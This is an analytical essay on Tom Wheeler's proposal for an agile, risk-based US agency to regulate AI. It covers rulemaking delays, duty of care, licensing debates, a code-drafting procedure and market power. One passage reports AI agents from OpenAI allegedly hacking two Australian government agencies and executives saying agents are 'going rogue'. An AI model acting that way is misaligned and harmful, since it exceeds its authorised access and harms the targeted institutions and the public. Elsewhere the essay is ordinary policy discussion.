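# Tom Wheeler's proposal for agile, risk-based regulation of AI

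## Why Wheeler thinks industrial-era rulemaking is too slow for AI

Tom Wheeler's proposal for artificial intelligence is mainly about how the US government writes and updates rules. Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcast and cable companies, from 2013 to 2017. He thinks the usual US rulemaking process suits the industries of a century ago and cannot keep up with software. He wants Congress to create an agency that would rank uses of AI by risk, have industry and the public draft codes of conduct, enforce those codes, and revise them as the technology changes. Wheeler, Phil Verveer and Gene Kimmelman drew up the design in 2020 for online platforms such as Google and Facebook, and called the regulator the Digital Platform Agency. Wheeler has applied the design to AI since 2023.

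Wheeler ran the trade associations of the cable and wireless industries and helped start several companies in cable, wireless and video (Brookings, *Tom Wheeler*). But he says chairing the FCC taught him that the old regulatory structure fails. At the launch of his book *Techlash*, he recalled running the commission in the digital era under a 1934 statute (Brookings, *Techlash*, 2023). Congress had updated the statute in 1996, when the internet "was AOL", as he told Lawfare's podcast (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler on AI Regulation*, 2024). The assumptions of 1934 and 1996 limited what the commission could decide.

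### How long a federal rule takes

An agency that wants to set binding rules for companies normally uses notice-and-comment rulemaking, the procedure in the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Anyone may then submit evidence and objections. The agency responds to them, revises the rule if it sees fit, and publishes a final version, which companies can challenge in court.

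*Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, describes much more work around those steps. Staff gather data, write up the options and win their managers' approval before a rulemaking officially begins, and they may work on an issue for years before that. Later laws require agencies to examine the effect on small businesses and to get clearance for new paperwork. Most agencies must also send significant rules to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which generally has 90 days for its review. It can review a rule twice, as a proposal and in final form.

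The auditors followed 16 rules that agencies finished between January 2006 and May 2008. The rules took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly fourteen. GAO warned that the sample did not represent all agencies or all rules. In a letter, Towns (2009), the chairman of the House committee that had asked for the study, reported averages of about one year at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), five and a half at the Environmental Protection Agency, and seven at the Food and Drug Administration. All three work under the APA, but the SEC, as an independent commission, did not at the time have to send its rules to the White House. Four SEC rules are too few to prove much, but they suggest that a good part of the delay comes from requirements that Congress and presidents have added to notice and comment.

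Other estimates are lower. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, found that economically significant rules took about two and a half years from their first listing on the regulatory agenda, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* reports a median of 13 months, with long delays concentrated in particular agencies. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration is notoriously slow. GAO found that its standards between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average, and the slowest took 19. Agencies can also skip the proposal stage in certain circumstances, according to a later GAO report, *Federal Rulemaking* (2012).

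Four years is a fair figure for a contested health or safety rule, but probably too high for federal rulemaking in general. Wheeler's argument holds even if rulemaking is faster. In Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*, he points out that ChatGPT gained over 100 million users in two months and that OpenAI released GPT-4 four months after ChatGPT. A regulator who needed only 13 months to write a rule about ChatGPT would still have finished it well after GPT-4 came out.

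### From Taylor's factory to the software update

Wheeler told Frazier and colleagues that regulation "tends to look like your pet", meaning that the officials who first oversaw industrial companies borrowed those companies' management methods. These methods came from Frederick W. Taylor, the theorist of "scientific management", who held that satisfactory results come "only through the enforced standardization of methods". Workers followed set instructions, supervisors checked the workers, and managers checked the supervisors. The goal, in Wheeler's words, was to "wring out initiative". Agencies likewise dictated how companies operated in order to get a result in the market. The most extreme form was utility-style regulation, in which an agency controls a company's prices, costs and operations in detail, as American regulators once did with railroads and telephone monopolies.

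Wheeler argues that this worked because technology spread slowly, giving people at the top of a company or an agency time to understand a new machine and issue instructions about it. *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions* (2020), his Shorenstein Center paper with Verveer and Kimmelman, cites the Stanford economist Paul David's finding that factories did not reach 50 percent electrification until four decades after the first central power station opened. On the podcast, Wheeler added that the telephone took 125 years from Alexander Graham Bell's invention to connect a billion people, while Android, Google's phone software, reached a billion users in less than six.

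Wheeler and his co-authors argue that digital companies have abandoned Taylor's management methods for agile development, in which they build software in short cycles, release it early and change it as users and tests reveal problems. Their classic example is the ordinary software update, whether Apple sends it to an iPhone or the Weather Channel to its app. They conclude that government, which once copied the management methods of the companies it oversaw, should now copy the ones companies use today.

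Participants in a George Washington University discussion used "agile regulation" to mean both agencies adopting agile methods in their own work and rules with built-in flexibility, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Summary*. Wheeler wants some of each. Under his proposal, the agency would use AI to watch the market, and it would enforce codes that their drafters can reopen when the technology changes.

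The weakest part of Wheeler's argument is his claim that legislators borrowed from Taylor. He offers a resemblance and a quotation, which don't show that legislators had Taylor in mind. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate the railroads in 1887, and Taylor's *The Principles of Scientific Management* came out in 1911, although factory owners had run tight hierarchies well before Taylor described them.

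The story also combines two separate complaints, one about what rules contain and one about how long officials take to write them. "Taylorism" is a fair label for a rule that dictates a company's procedures, but it explains very little about notice and comment, which has no counterpart in factory management. An agency can write a flexible rule through the slow procedure, and with the right exemptions it can write a very detailed one quickly. Wheeler's position on procedure has shifted. In the 2020 Shorenstein Center paper, the new agency would follow the APA, with deadlines and a drafting council added. By 2024 he was telling Frazier and Rozenshtein that the structure he had in mind "is not the Administrative Procedure Act". Georgetown Law (2025) published a proposal that goes further, with new statutes to replace the relevant parts of the APA for digital regulators.

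### Whether the pace is really new

The adoption figures are better evidence, but they should be given less weight than they first suggest. When Bell patented the telephone in 1876, the world had roughly 1.4 billion people, so reaching a billion users was bound to take a long time, and each of them needed a wire. Android came preinstalled on phones that people were buying anyway, and it used networks that already existed. David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* also complicates the comparison, because it explains why computers, like electric motors before them, were taking so long to raise productivity. On that view, a digital technology can reach people very quickly and still take decades to change how firms work. The speed of reaching people probably matters more to a regulator, because a scammer can clone a voice from three seconds of audio long before firms have reorganized around the technology.

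Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota and one of the podcast's hosts, asked why regulation between the late 19th century and 1960 should be called sclerotic. Americans went through enormous technological change in that period, he said, perhaps more than they are going through now. Wheeler agreed that "an awful lot of change occurred" but said it came more slowly than change does today, citing the electricity and telephone figures.

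That is a reasonable answer, but it gives up any claim that AI changes more than electricity did. Wheeler's argument now depends on speed, on the shrinking time between a technology's arrival and its use by nearly everyone. The rest of his reply doesn't fit this argument well. He said the old system was sclerotic because agencies tended to wait for serious abuse before they acted and the process then dragged on. Neither fault depends on fast technology. If regulators were late even when factories took forty years to electrify, the 2020 paper's claim that top-down oversight was "sufficient" in its day looks too generous. Wheeler could argue that the old procedure never worked very well, which may be a stronger case against it than the one he makes.

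### What the executives told him

Wheeler uses his experience at the FCC to explain why flexible rules are hard to get. Chief executives used to visit him and complain that tight regulation stifled innovation and took away their reason to invest. He told Frazier and colleagues that he tried three times to write effects-based rules, which state the result a company must achieve or avoid and let the company choose how. The executives came back and called this "regulatory uncertainty". Wheeler concluded that they wanted no regulation at all. He, Verveer and Kimmelman had made the same point about digital companies in 2020.

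Wheeler's account of the lobbying is easy to believe, particularly because he used to run industry lobbying groups, but it is a little hasty as an argument. He names neither the executives nor the three rules, and both complaints can be true at once. Under a detailed rule, a company knows exactly how to stay out of trouble but can't do anything else. Under a general rule, it is free to experiment but learns whether it broke the law when the agency or a court decides. A company can honestly object to both. The story does show that agile regulation will not end industry opposition, and that whoever writes an effects-based rule has to make it definite enough for companies to know how to comply.

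### The case for regulating less

Many people accept Wheeler's premise but draw the opposite conclusion. Adam Thierer, an analyst who favours light regulation, argues in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* (Thierer 2022) that Congress has failed to keep up with technology and that the agencies it delegates to "are overwhelmed too". The fullest recent version of this argument comes from Mark Jamison of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. In *To Lead in Tech, Congress May Need to Lead Less*, Jamison (2026) writes that businesses succeed by adapting quickly and that government institutions are "far less agile". Wheeler wants agencies to learn new habits, but Jamison thinks they can't, because they collect responsibilities over time and interest groups form around the rules and defend them. He would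 instead rely more on the separate decisions of customers, companies, investors and employees.

Jamison's evidence is the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which opened American telephone and cable markets to competition. Congress wrote detailed rules for industries that digital technology was already breaking down, and the requirement that local telephone companies share their networks led to years of litigation. Reed Hundt, who chaired the FCC when the act passed, now wants a commission for AI. Jamison (2026) answered in *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* that such a commission would write rules that "freeze in time" industries that would otherwise change fast.

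Wheeler draws the opposite lesson from the same law. In Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), he praises Congress for leaving the path of technology open in 1996 and giving the FCC power over the chokepoints that established companies controlled. The commission followed with more than 100 rulemakings and other actions, all under the APA, which fits poorly with his complaint about sclerotic procedure. He also admits that "scale won" as the telephone and cable industries consolidated again. Wheeler thinks this consolidation calls for a more vigilant regulator, whereas Jamison thinks companies that grow very large without government favours do so because customers choose them. The history cannot really settle this disagreement. John Mayo, a Georgetown economist who contributed to the same volume as Jamison, cautions that the act's effects are hard to separate from those of the internet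 and the mobile phone, which arrived at the same time.

Jamison's conclusion holds only if leaving fast-moving companies alone does less harm than slow rules do. Wheeler replies by pointing to the last twenty years of online platforms, when companies largely made their own rules and the public ended up with less privacy, concentrated markets and misinformation. That record does not show that an agency would have done better, which is the sceptics' strongest point. The economist George Ford notes in *Beware of Calls for a New Digital Regulator* that Wheeler's proposed regulator would have presidentially appointed, Senate-confirmed commissioners with a cap on how many may come from one party, just like the agencies Wheeler calls inflexible. Wheeler counts on new staff with digital expertise and on freedom from what he calls the "muscle memory" of an old agency.

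Recent Supreme Court decisions are a further obstacle because, as Jamison points out, they limit agencies' power to interpret ambiguous statutes. In 2020, Wheeler and his co-authors asked Congress to make companies' obligations "as general and flexible as circumstances permit", and such language is now more likely to be challenged in court. Congress could partly address this by stating explicitly that the agency may define those obligations.

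Wheeler and Jamison agree more about the content of rules than their conclusions suggest. Jamison still wants some rules, provided they "define boundaries rather than prescribe actions", which is consistent with Wheeler's view. They disagree about who should move a boundary once the technology has passed it. Wheeler would give that job to a standing agency, while Jamison would rather have few boundaries that need moving.

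## Deciding what to regulate: risks and effects rather than technology

The agency Wheeler proposes would first identify which uses of AI can do serious harm, and would set lighter rules for the rest. He tried an early version of this approach at the FCC to address the danger of attacks on communications networks.

### The cybersecurity precedent

In February 2014 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, published a Cybersecurity Framework. Companies can use it to judge which attacks threaten them and where their protection falls short. *Delving Into FCC's Damn Important Cybersecurity Report*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, describes the framework as a voluntary tool that each company fits to its own needs and tolerance for risk. This suited Wheeler, who thought a compliance checklist could not keep up with how fast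 information moves, as Eggerton reported in *FCC's Wheeler*.

In June 2014, Wheeler announced a "new regulatory paradigm" for cybersecurity in *Remarks of FCC Chairman Tom Wheeler American Enterprise Institute*. The FCC would rely first on industry and the market and keep other options in reserve. FedScoop's *FCC chairman issues bold vision for improving cybersecurity* (2014) reported that he wanted something "more measurably effective" than voluntary best practices. It also noted that nobody had verifiable data on how many companies used the NIST framework, or proof that it was improving security.

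An industry-led committee that advises the FCC then spent a year adapting the framework for communications companies. NCTA, the cable industry's trade association, said more than 100 experts took part. Next TV's *Wheeler* reported that the committee mainly proposed that companies voluntarily meet the FCC periodically to explain how they managed their risks. Wheeler promised them confidentiality and said the FCC would not use the meetings to write regulations. In return he wanted evidence that went beyond "glossy PowerPoints", though he admitted it was hard to tell whether a company's risk management worked.

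His promise weakened the threat of regulation behind the scheme. The FCC could still regulate if voluntary efforts failed, but it had agreed not to use what might be its best evidence of failure. The episode is good evidence of what Wheeler prefers, but it provides little evidence about whether his approach works.

In a 2019 paper on 5G mobile networks, Wheeler and David Simpson, the retired admiral who had led the FCC's security work, argued that companies owe the public a duty of care in cybersecurity. Wheeler later applied the same ideas to AI. In his 2023 Brookings essay on the challenges of AI regulation, he calls NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework "table stakes", meaning the minimum that any oversight should include.

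By 2023, Wheeler trusted companies less than he had in 2015, when he told a security conference that businesses relying on communications networks had the "financial incentive" to get security right. He now expected the pursuit of profit to outpace any safeguards, and he wanted obligations that an agency could enforce.

### Old abuses, platform harms and unknown effects

The 2023 essay sorts the harms of AI into three classes, which differ mainly in how much existing law can do about them. It can do the most about old abuses, such as fraud and discrimination. AI lets a scammer automate everything from choosing the victim to delivering the message, and employers who use it to hire or set pay may break discrimination law without meaning to. Wheeler thinks regulators already have the statutes they need to address these abuses and lack only the initiative. He often quotes Lina Khan, who chaired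 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden: "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books."

Khan extended this argument in autumn 2026. According to Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026), she wants to hold AI companies liable for such products. She also published an opinion article on the laws that already apply to AI companies, which she discussed on NPR in *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers, 2026). In *A Reminder From Lina Khan*, Wright (2026) cites a 1934 Supreme Court decision, probably *FTC v. R.F. Keppel & Bro.*, against the kind of "race to the bottom" that people now fear in AI. The Court let the FTC stop a company from selling candy to children by lottery, partly because rivals had to copy the practice or lose sales. By that reasoning,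 a developer that skips safety work to keep up with competitors might already be breaking the law.

Wheeler is less confident in the old statutes. In Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency*, he points out that the FTC's main law dates from 1914, and that agencies working sector by sector do not produce a national policy. Khan's position is closer to his than her headlines suggest. In an October interview covered in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), she said that "Congress needs to legislate", as it had for railroads, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power. She also distrusted the FTC's new investigation of AI companies, because its chair has said that President Trump decides what the agency does. It is hard to expect an agency in that position to show initiative, which Wheeler thought was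 the one thing regulators lacked.

The second class is harms that online platforms already cause and that US law has never properly addressed, such as lost privacy, concentrated markets and misinformation. AI makes them worse partly because companies with large stores of personal data can train better models. Wheeler wants Congress to deal with the platforms' underlying conduct first, since a law that covered only AI would leave the data collection in place. Misinformation is the hardest of these harms to regulate. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, warns that rules on content moderation could face First Amendment challenges, and better drafting of codes would not remove that obstacle.

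Finally, there are the effects of AI itself, many of which nobody can yet foresee. Regulators can't prohibit effects they can't foresee, so Wheeler relies on general obligations. Companies would have to study their models continuously and give academics, officials and civil society groups access to them. They would also have to tell people when they are dealing with AI, label synthetic audio and video, and keep their systems under human supervision.

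Some recent incidents fit more than one class. ABC News reported that OpenAI had disclosed hacks of two Australian government agencies within about a week, amid claims by chief executives that AI agents were "going rogue". Hacking is an old offence, but hacking laws usually require intent, and an AI company may not have intended what its agent did. Asked whether executives could still be responsible, Khan said that developing agents in the same way after a pattern of dangerous behaviour raises "very serious questions". Khan's argument is about carelessness, which leads to the central obligation in Wheeler's scheme.

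### Duty of care and the talking toy

A duty of care is the common-law obligation of anyone who provides a product or service to anticipate and reduce the harm it may cause. Wheeler describes it as essentially a "do no harm" expectation, which is stricter than the usual legal test of whether a company took reasonable care against harm it could foresee. That test makes the duty a weak tool against unknown effects, because a company can argue that nobody foresaw them. The research and outside access that Wheeler also wants would help, because a company could not easily call a danger unforeseeable after outside researchers had warned about it.

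The duty requires a company to be careful but does not define what result is good enough. Effects-based standards are meant to define that result. Wheeler's favourite example is Tickle Me Elmo, a battery-powered talking toy. *Licensing AI is not the answer* (Brookings, 2024) explains that the toy gave off a weak radio signal, so it had to meet the FCC's criteria for avoiding interference with other uses of the airwaves. The FCC was not concerned with how the manufacturer designed it. A similar rule for AI might forbid discriminatory results from a hiring system and leave the choice of model to the system's maker.

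Regulating effects is harder for AI than Wheeler's Elmo example suggests. Engineers can measure a radio signal and compare it with a limit, but nobody has a comparable instrument for manipulation or lost privacy. Wheeler also cites building codes, which he says set standards for things like earthquake resilience without dictating "how to drive a nail". But American residential codes do include tables that give the number and size of nails for each joint. A small builder would rather follow a table than pay an engineer to prove that a wall is strong enough. Small AI companies may well want similarly specific rules, because these would reduce the regulatory uncertainty that the executives complained about to Wheeler.

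### Measuring the risk

In his Brookings essay proposing a new agency, Wheeler makes "identification and quantification of risk" the regulator's first job. His examples come from the extremes, with online gaming and spam filters at the low end and threats to personal or national security at the high end. The agency would publish a report identifying and quantifying a problem before anyone drafts a code, so presumably its own staff would do the measuring.

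Wheeler does not say what scale would be used to measure risk, or how to weigh a small chance of disaster against a minor harm that happens every day. Nor does he say what happens when a risk estimate is wrong. An advisory group would track the results of each code and could start the process again, but this would correct an underestimate only after the harm had begun to show. Wheeler had the same problem with network security, where he wanted benchmarks but found them hard to define.

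General-purpose models make ranking by use even harder. A spam filter only filters spam, but a chatbot that sorts someone's email may also be able to write malicious code. President Biden's executive order on AI avoided this problem by singling out models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The AI Now Institute objects that this threshold was just above the largest model then active, so it exempted every system in use. The institute also objects that risk depends heavily on where people use a system.

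Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, also reject thresholds based purely on computing power. They would at first regulate only "material" risks, those that could disrupt human health or financial markets or that would be hard to correct. They list only cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. Someone would still have to decide when a model poses such a risk, but a regulator could start work with this definition, which it could not do with Wheeler's examples.

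### The dispute over licensing

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the Senate for an agency that would license AI projects "above a certain scale of capabilities". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed something similar. Wheeler was doubtful at once, though he acknowledged that some form of licensing might have a role. He was much more hostile to the idea in his February 2024 essay.

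Wheeler argued that a licence is an act of exclusion that protects the companies that have one. It also moves competition from the market to a government office, where large companies can use their political influence. He had seen this at the FCC, which oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves. The government originally used broadcast licences to prevent interference and to promote a diversity of voices, competition and fairness. Over the years, broadcasters kept their licences while persuading the government to weaken or drop those expectations.

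Wheeler also thought that licensing would miss much of the market, because anyone can download and modify an open model. He compared unlicensed AI to pirate radio. While he chaired the FCC, it shut down an illegal station that consisted of a laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. "Pirate AI" would be just as easy to set up, and less powerful models can still produce convincing fake audio and video. He concluded that Altman had "two-thirds of the right idea", because he accepted the standards and the agency but wanted them to cover every provider of AI.

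Wheeler's experience makes the comparison with spectrum seem stronger than it is. Two stations on the same frequency drown each other out, so the FCC has to limit how many can broadcast. An AI regulator could license every company that passed its tests. The cost of those tests would be a real barrier for a small firm, but that is a different problem from a fixed number of licenses. Open models are also a problem for Wheeler's own plan, because an agency that can't find an unlicensed model in someone's home will have just as much trouble enforcing a code of conduct there.

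Proposals from 2026 address some of his objections. Beier and MacCarthy would require a licence for every frontier model, meaning the most advanced general-purpose systems. Approved independent auditors would examine each model against NIST standards. If the government did not act on an audit within a set time, it would count as approved, as happens with large mergers under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Transformer described in "The strongest AI bills yet", would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

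Limiting licences to frontier models spares most small companies, and a deadline keeps officials from delaying an application indefinitely. However, with a deadline, an understaffed agency could approve a dangerous model by doing nothing. Wheeler's worry about incumbents also still applies. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed an Illinois law that requires annual outside audits of large models. They may sincerely want more safety, but they can also afford auditors more easily than a new competitor can. The AI Now Institute cites an estimate that company fees fund 65 percent of the Food and Drug Administration's work, and it thinks this gives drug companies leverage over their regulator.

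The same group nevertheless makes the best case for approval before sale. The FDA can challenge very large companies because it can keep a drug off the market, whereas the biggest technology companies treat fines as a routine expense. The agency Wheeler proposes could only punish companies after they broke a code, and he doesn't explain why those penalties would work better than the FTC's.

Even without a licensing law, AI companies may now face a form of licensing. Beier and MacCarthy say the Trump administration already runs a "secretive, ad hoc licensing system" through export controls, which it used as a "kill switch" in a dispute over the Mythos and Fable models. A public procedure with known standards would improve on that system, even for someone who dislikes licences.

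### Harm that nobody can undo

Wheeler has generally treated extreme risks as a distraction. In 2024 he wrote that the practical problems of AI would shape civilization "long before the hypothetical apocalypse". The subject has since become harder to put off. In September 2026 he joined the Brookings podcast discussion *Weighing the existential risks of AI and the proposals to prevent them*.

Penalties after the fact are inadequate for an engineered pandemic, but an effects-based standard can be enforced before harm occurs. Officials check a building's plans long before an earthquake, and manufacturers must show that devices like Elmo meet the FCC's limits before selling them. Wheeler could therefore keep his standards and require companies to prove compliance before release. In practice, this would closely resemble the approval he opposes, except that it would be open to any company that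 passed.

It is harder to prove that an AI model is safe than that a building is. An engineer can calculate how a steel frame will respond to shaking, but testers who fail to get dangerous behaviour out of a model can't be sure that nobody else will. For the most powerful systems, regulators therefore probably need to prescribe some precautions as well as results. Wheeler partly accepts this in the licensing essay, where he says that government may dictate some of the operations of the most powerful models, such as the use of red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses. It is sensible to require approval where AI poses one of the few risks on Beier and MacCarthy's list, and to use Wheeler's lighter method for most other uses of AI.

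### From risk to market power

In his February 2026 Brookings essay on the Telecommunications Act, Wheeler writes that regulating what models do "matters but is not the essential governance problem". He is now more concerned with who controls what other companies need to build AI products. He pictures the industry as a stack, with chips at the bottom, then cloud computing, models, and applications at the top. As competition drives down the profit on models, he expects their owners to move into applications and use their control of the lower layers to keep rivals out.

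He proposes to deal with this in two steps, both under an independent expert agency:

1. Companies that control essential inputs would have to offer them on fair and non-discriminatory terms. This obligation would apply ex ante, before anyone had shown harm, and would cover computing power, access to models, and the default settings and bundles through which products reach users.
2. The agency would then govern the effects of AI ex post, through safety evaluations, audits, consumer and civil rights protection, and antitrust cases.

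Wheeler says the second step is impossible without the first, because nobody can audit a system they cannot see or test. This conflates access for inspectors with access for competitors. An inspector can examine a model without the developer having to sell it to competitors, just as a bank examiner can read a bank's books without publishing them. Wheeler also makes the first step subject to "national security and safety protections". An agency would have to evaluate a model's safety before it could decide whether rivals should have access to it, so part of the second step would have to come first.

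The change affects which companies get the closest attention. The 2023 plan would impose strict rules on a small company with a dangerous product but not on a large company with a harmless one. Under the two-step framework, the large company has obligations if it controls an essential input, whatever its product does.

In *The empty national AI policy framework* (Brookings, March 2026), Wheeler and Bill Baer, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, criticize a White House plan that asked Congress to protect children, promote innovation and preserve American leadership. They think the plan lists the effects of AI but ignores their cause, which is that a handful of executives make the important decisions and answer mainly to themselves and their shareholders. They want those executives to be accountable, competitors to have access, and an expert agency to enforce both.

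Concentrated power explains some of the harms on Wheeler's original list, particularly the loss of privacy and the lack of competition, but it explains much less of the harm done by a scammer with a downloaded model. Opening the market to more companies could even make AI less safe, since the race to the bottom that worries Khan comes from companies competing too hard.

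## How a code of conduct would be written, enforced and revised

When Wheeler's agency decided that some use of AI needed a rule, it would normally ask a panel of company and public representatives to draft one rather than write the rule itself. The panel would produce a behavioral code, meaning a code of conduct on how companies treat people and competitors, and the agency would decide whether to make it binding. *A New Approach to Regulation*, an appendix to Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman's *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions in the U.S.* (2020), sets out the steps.

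### The 2020 procedure

Members of the public or companies could petition for a code, and the drafting panel or the agency's commissioners could propose one by majority vote. In every case, drafting would begin only after the commissioners voted to open a consultation. They would have no deadline for answering a petition.

The panel, called the Code Council, would have equal numbers of industry and public members, all with expertise in digital technology and its social and economic effects. Members would serve three-year terms, with a third of the seats turning over each year. The chair would alternate annually between industry and public members. The Council would meet at least once a month, debate in public and use the agency's staff.

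The group drafting the code would have up to six months to gather evidence, write a draft and send it to the agency, with minority reports if members disagreed. The agency would then take public comments for up to three months. The commissioners would review the draft and the comments, with no time limit, and then vote by majority to adopt the code, reject it or amend it line by line. They would publish their reasons.

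The even split stops companies from outvoting the public, but industry members who stick together can keep the Council from reaching a majority. The agency could get around them by making a rule alone. It would publish its own proposal, take comments for up to six months, and wait at least six months before adopting anything, except in an emergency. Wheeler and his co-authors want this power as a backstop and as a threat, since they think companies often accept the need for a code only when the alternative is regulation. Acting alone could also be faster, because the Council route allows nine months before the commissioners begin their review. Commissioners in a hurry would be tempted to skip the Council, though they would lose its expertise.

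The agency could fine companies, issue injunctions, and demand documents and testimony. People who claimed a violation had harmed them could bring their own case within three years, in federal court or before the agency. Wheeler and colleagues complain that platform companies now risk only "a monetary or behavioral slap on the wrist", but they don't specify in their enforcement plan how large the new fines should be. The agency's power to impose fines is less secure than it looked in 2020. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people the SEC accuses of fraud have a right to a jury trial before they pay civil penalties. A company could try the same argument against fines that Wheeler's agency imposed in its own hearings.

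### What Wheeler changed for AI

Wheeler's 2023 Brookings essay reduced the procedure to six steps and gave the agency a larger role at the start. Under the 2020 proposal, the Council would have built its own factual record. In the AI version, the agency sets a timetable and presents a "prosecutor's brief", a detailed report that measures the problem and suggests remedies. This would make it harder for companies to use up the drafting period by disputing whether a problem exists. But the agency would need staff who could do this research, and the essay sets no deadline for them to complete it.

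The drafting group would include the agency, industry and civil society, so the other drafters would learn early what the agency was likely to reject. But commissioners may be reluctant to reject a draft their own staff helped write, and that reluctance would weaken the line-by-line review that follows.

The biggest improvement over the 2020 paper is a process for revising the code after it takes effect. An advisory group from industry, universities and civil society would track the results and identify new problems, "to begin the whole process again". The 2020 paper had only a general remark that industry or others could prompt an update.

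Wheeler's six steps leave out the public comment period, the agency's power to make rules alone, and private lawsuits. He may have meant these to carry over from the 2020 proposal, since he doesn't reject any of them. Without a comment period, a small developer with no seat in the drafting group might have no chance to object.

### A disclosure code, with dates

One thing Wheeler wants from AI companies is disclosure that a person is dealing with an AI. Suppose that Congress had already created the agency, and that it combined the 2020 time limits with the 2023 additions. A disclosure code might then go through these stages:

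- **February 1, 2027:** The commissioners vote to open a consultation and publish their brief, which might include evidence on how often callers mistake an AI voice for a human one.
- **August 1, 2027:** The drafters' six months run out, and they send the agency a code.
- **November 1, 2027:** The three months of public comment end.
- **No fixed date:** The commissioners finish their review and vote.

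The drafters could easily agree on how to treat a customer-service chatbot, but they would also have to consider harder cases, such as an email that an AI agent sends from its user's account or a reply that a human clerk approves with one click. An effects-based code might require companies to make sure an ordinary person knows from the start that no human is answering, and let each company decide how.

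If the commissioners took three months over their review, they would adopt the code in February 2028, a year after the first vote. That is much faster than the four years GAO found for its sample of rules, but only slightly faster than the Cato Institute's median of 13 months and about the same as the average for the SEC's four rules in the GAO study. The 2020 paper describes a similar commission, so the Code Council may be little faster than an ordinary commission that works efficiently. The year also excludes the research for the brief and any lawsuit over the finished code.

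AI companies can move much faster than this. Wheeler complains that OpenAI needed only four months to follow ChatGPT with GPT-4, but his own procedure includes nine months of drafting and comment. A hypothetical company that released four models every seven weeks would release about 22 in that time.

The number of releases matters little for a disclosure code, because a company can tell callers that they are speaking to an AI whichever model is answering. The code would go out of date only if companies started using AI in a way the drafters had not considered, which happens less often than a new model is released. The delay would do more damage to a code on, say, safeguards against hacking, because each new model may be able to do things the drafters thought impossible when they began.

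### How agile the procedure is

Wheeler says regulators should work the way software companies do. His procedure includes some features of agile software development but omits the ones that make it fast.

| Practice in software | Counterpart in Wheeler's procedure |
|---|---|
| Cycles of a few weeks | Nine months for drafting and comment, then a review with no deadline |
| Release to a few users first | None |
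| Feedback from use | Petitions, the agency's own monitoring with AI, and the 2023 advisory group |
| Quick fixes | Agency rules in under six months, but only in an emergency |
| Rollback to the previous version | None |

The most serious gap is probably that Wheeler gives the commissioners no quick way to fix a code after they adopt it, though they can edit it line by line beforehand. If the advisory group found that one definition in the disclosure code was letting companies avoid it, its only remedy would be to restart the whole process.

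Rollback is harder to provide. A software company can restore yesterday's version because it controls the product. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency generally has to go through rulemaking again to repeal a rule. Some of this slowness is worth keeping. The executives who complained to Wheeler about regulatory uncertainty would have much stronger grounds for complaint if their legal duties changed every two weeks, and people who rely on a protection should have a chance to object before an agency removes it. Still, Congress could let the agency test a code on a few companies, give each code an expiry date, or allow small amendments after 30 days of comment. Any of these would bring the procedure closer to agile development.

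The Code Council resembles the bodies that set technical standards. Wheeler and his co-authors call their process a variant of standards development, and in his 2023 essay he cites mobile phone networks, which have gone from 1G to 5G as companies agreed on new standards. This is a realistic model for a committee of competing companies, but new generations have arrived only about once a decade, with revisions to the standards in between.

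Companies also have a reason to follow technical standards that they don't have with behavioral codes. In 1895, makers of fire sprinklers met insurers in Boston because sprinkler and piping installations were inconsistent. The meeting led to the National Fire Protection Association, which now has more than 275 codes and standards. A manufacturer whose pipes don't fit will lose customers, and an insurer pays when a building burns down. But a company may gain customers by hiding its use of AI, so someone has to enforce the code.

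### The wireless industry's voluntary code

Before he became a regulator, Wheeler helped set up the Consumer Code for Wireless Service, a voluntary code on how mobile phone companies treat their customers. It was meant to show that the industry could oversee itself and did not need regulation. He and his co-authors recall in *A New Approach to Regulation* that the negotiations took "innumerable hours" because the industry needed a consensus, which gave every company a veto.

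Years later, as a regulator, Wheeler asked the industry to add a provision on unlocking phones, so that customers who had paid for a phone could use it on a competitor's network. Most companies complied, including all the major ones, but some did not, and nobody could make them. The companies that had complied were unhappy that others had not.

The 2020 paper treats the phone-unlocking episode both as proof that industry codes work and as a reason to make them mandatory. The case for voluntary codes is stronger than it sounds, because if every major company unlocked its phones, most customers presumably got what Wheeler wanted. But the companies had good reason to avoid a binding rule, so the episode mostly shows that large, well-known companies will accept a modest request from a regulator who might otherwise impose one.

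Companies that ignore an AI code may cause much of the harm. A small AI company that refused to identify its voice agents could supply them to scammers who call anyone, whereas a small phone company that refused to unlock phones inconvenienced its own customers. Under the Code Council, no AI company would have the veto that each phone company had, and if the agency could find companies that never agreed to the code, it could fine them too.

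### Self-regulation and the 2026 accord

AI companies have started to propose standards. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a US-led standards body that would work with other democracies. In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Wheeler urged governments to accept the offer on the condition that government and civil society take part and the standards are enforceable. He argued that voluntary compliance makes the outcome "only a suggestion, not a standard".

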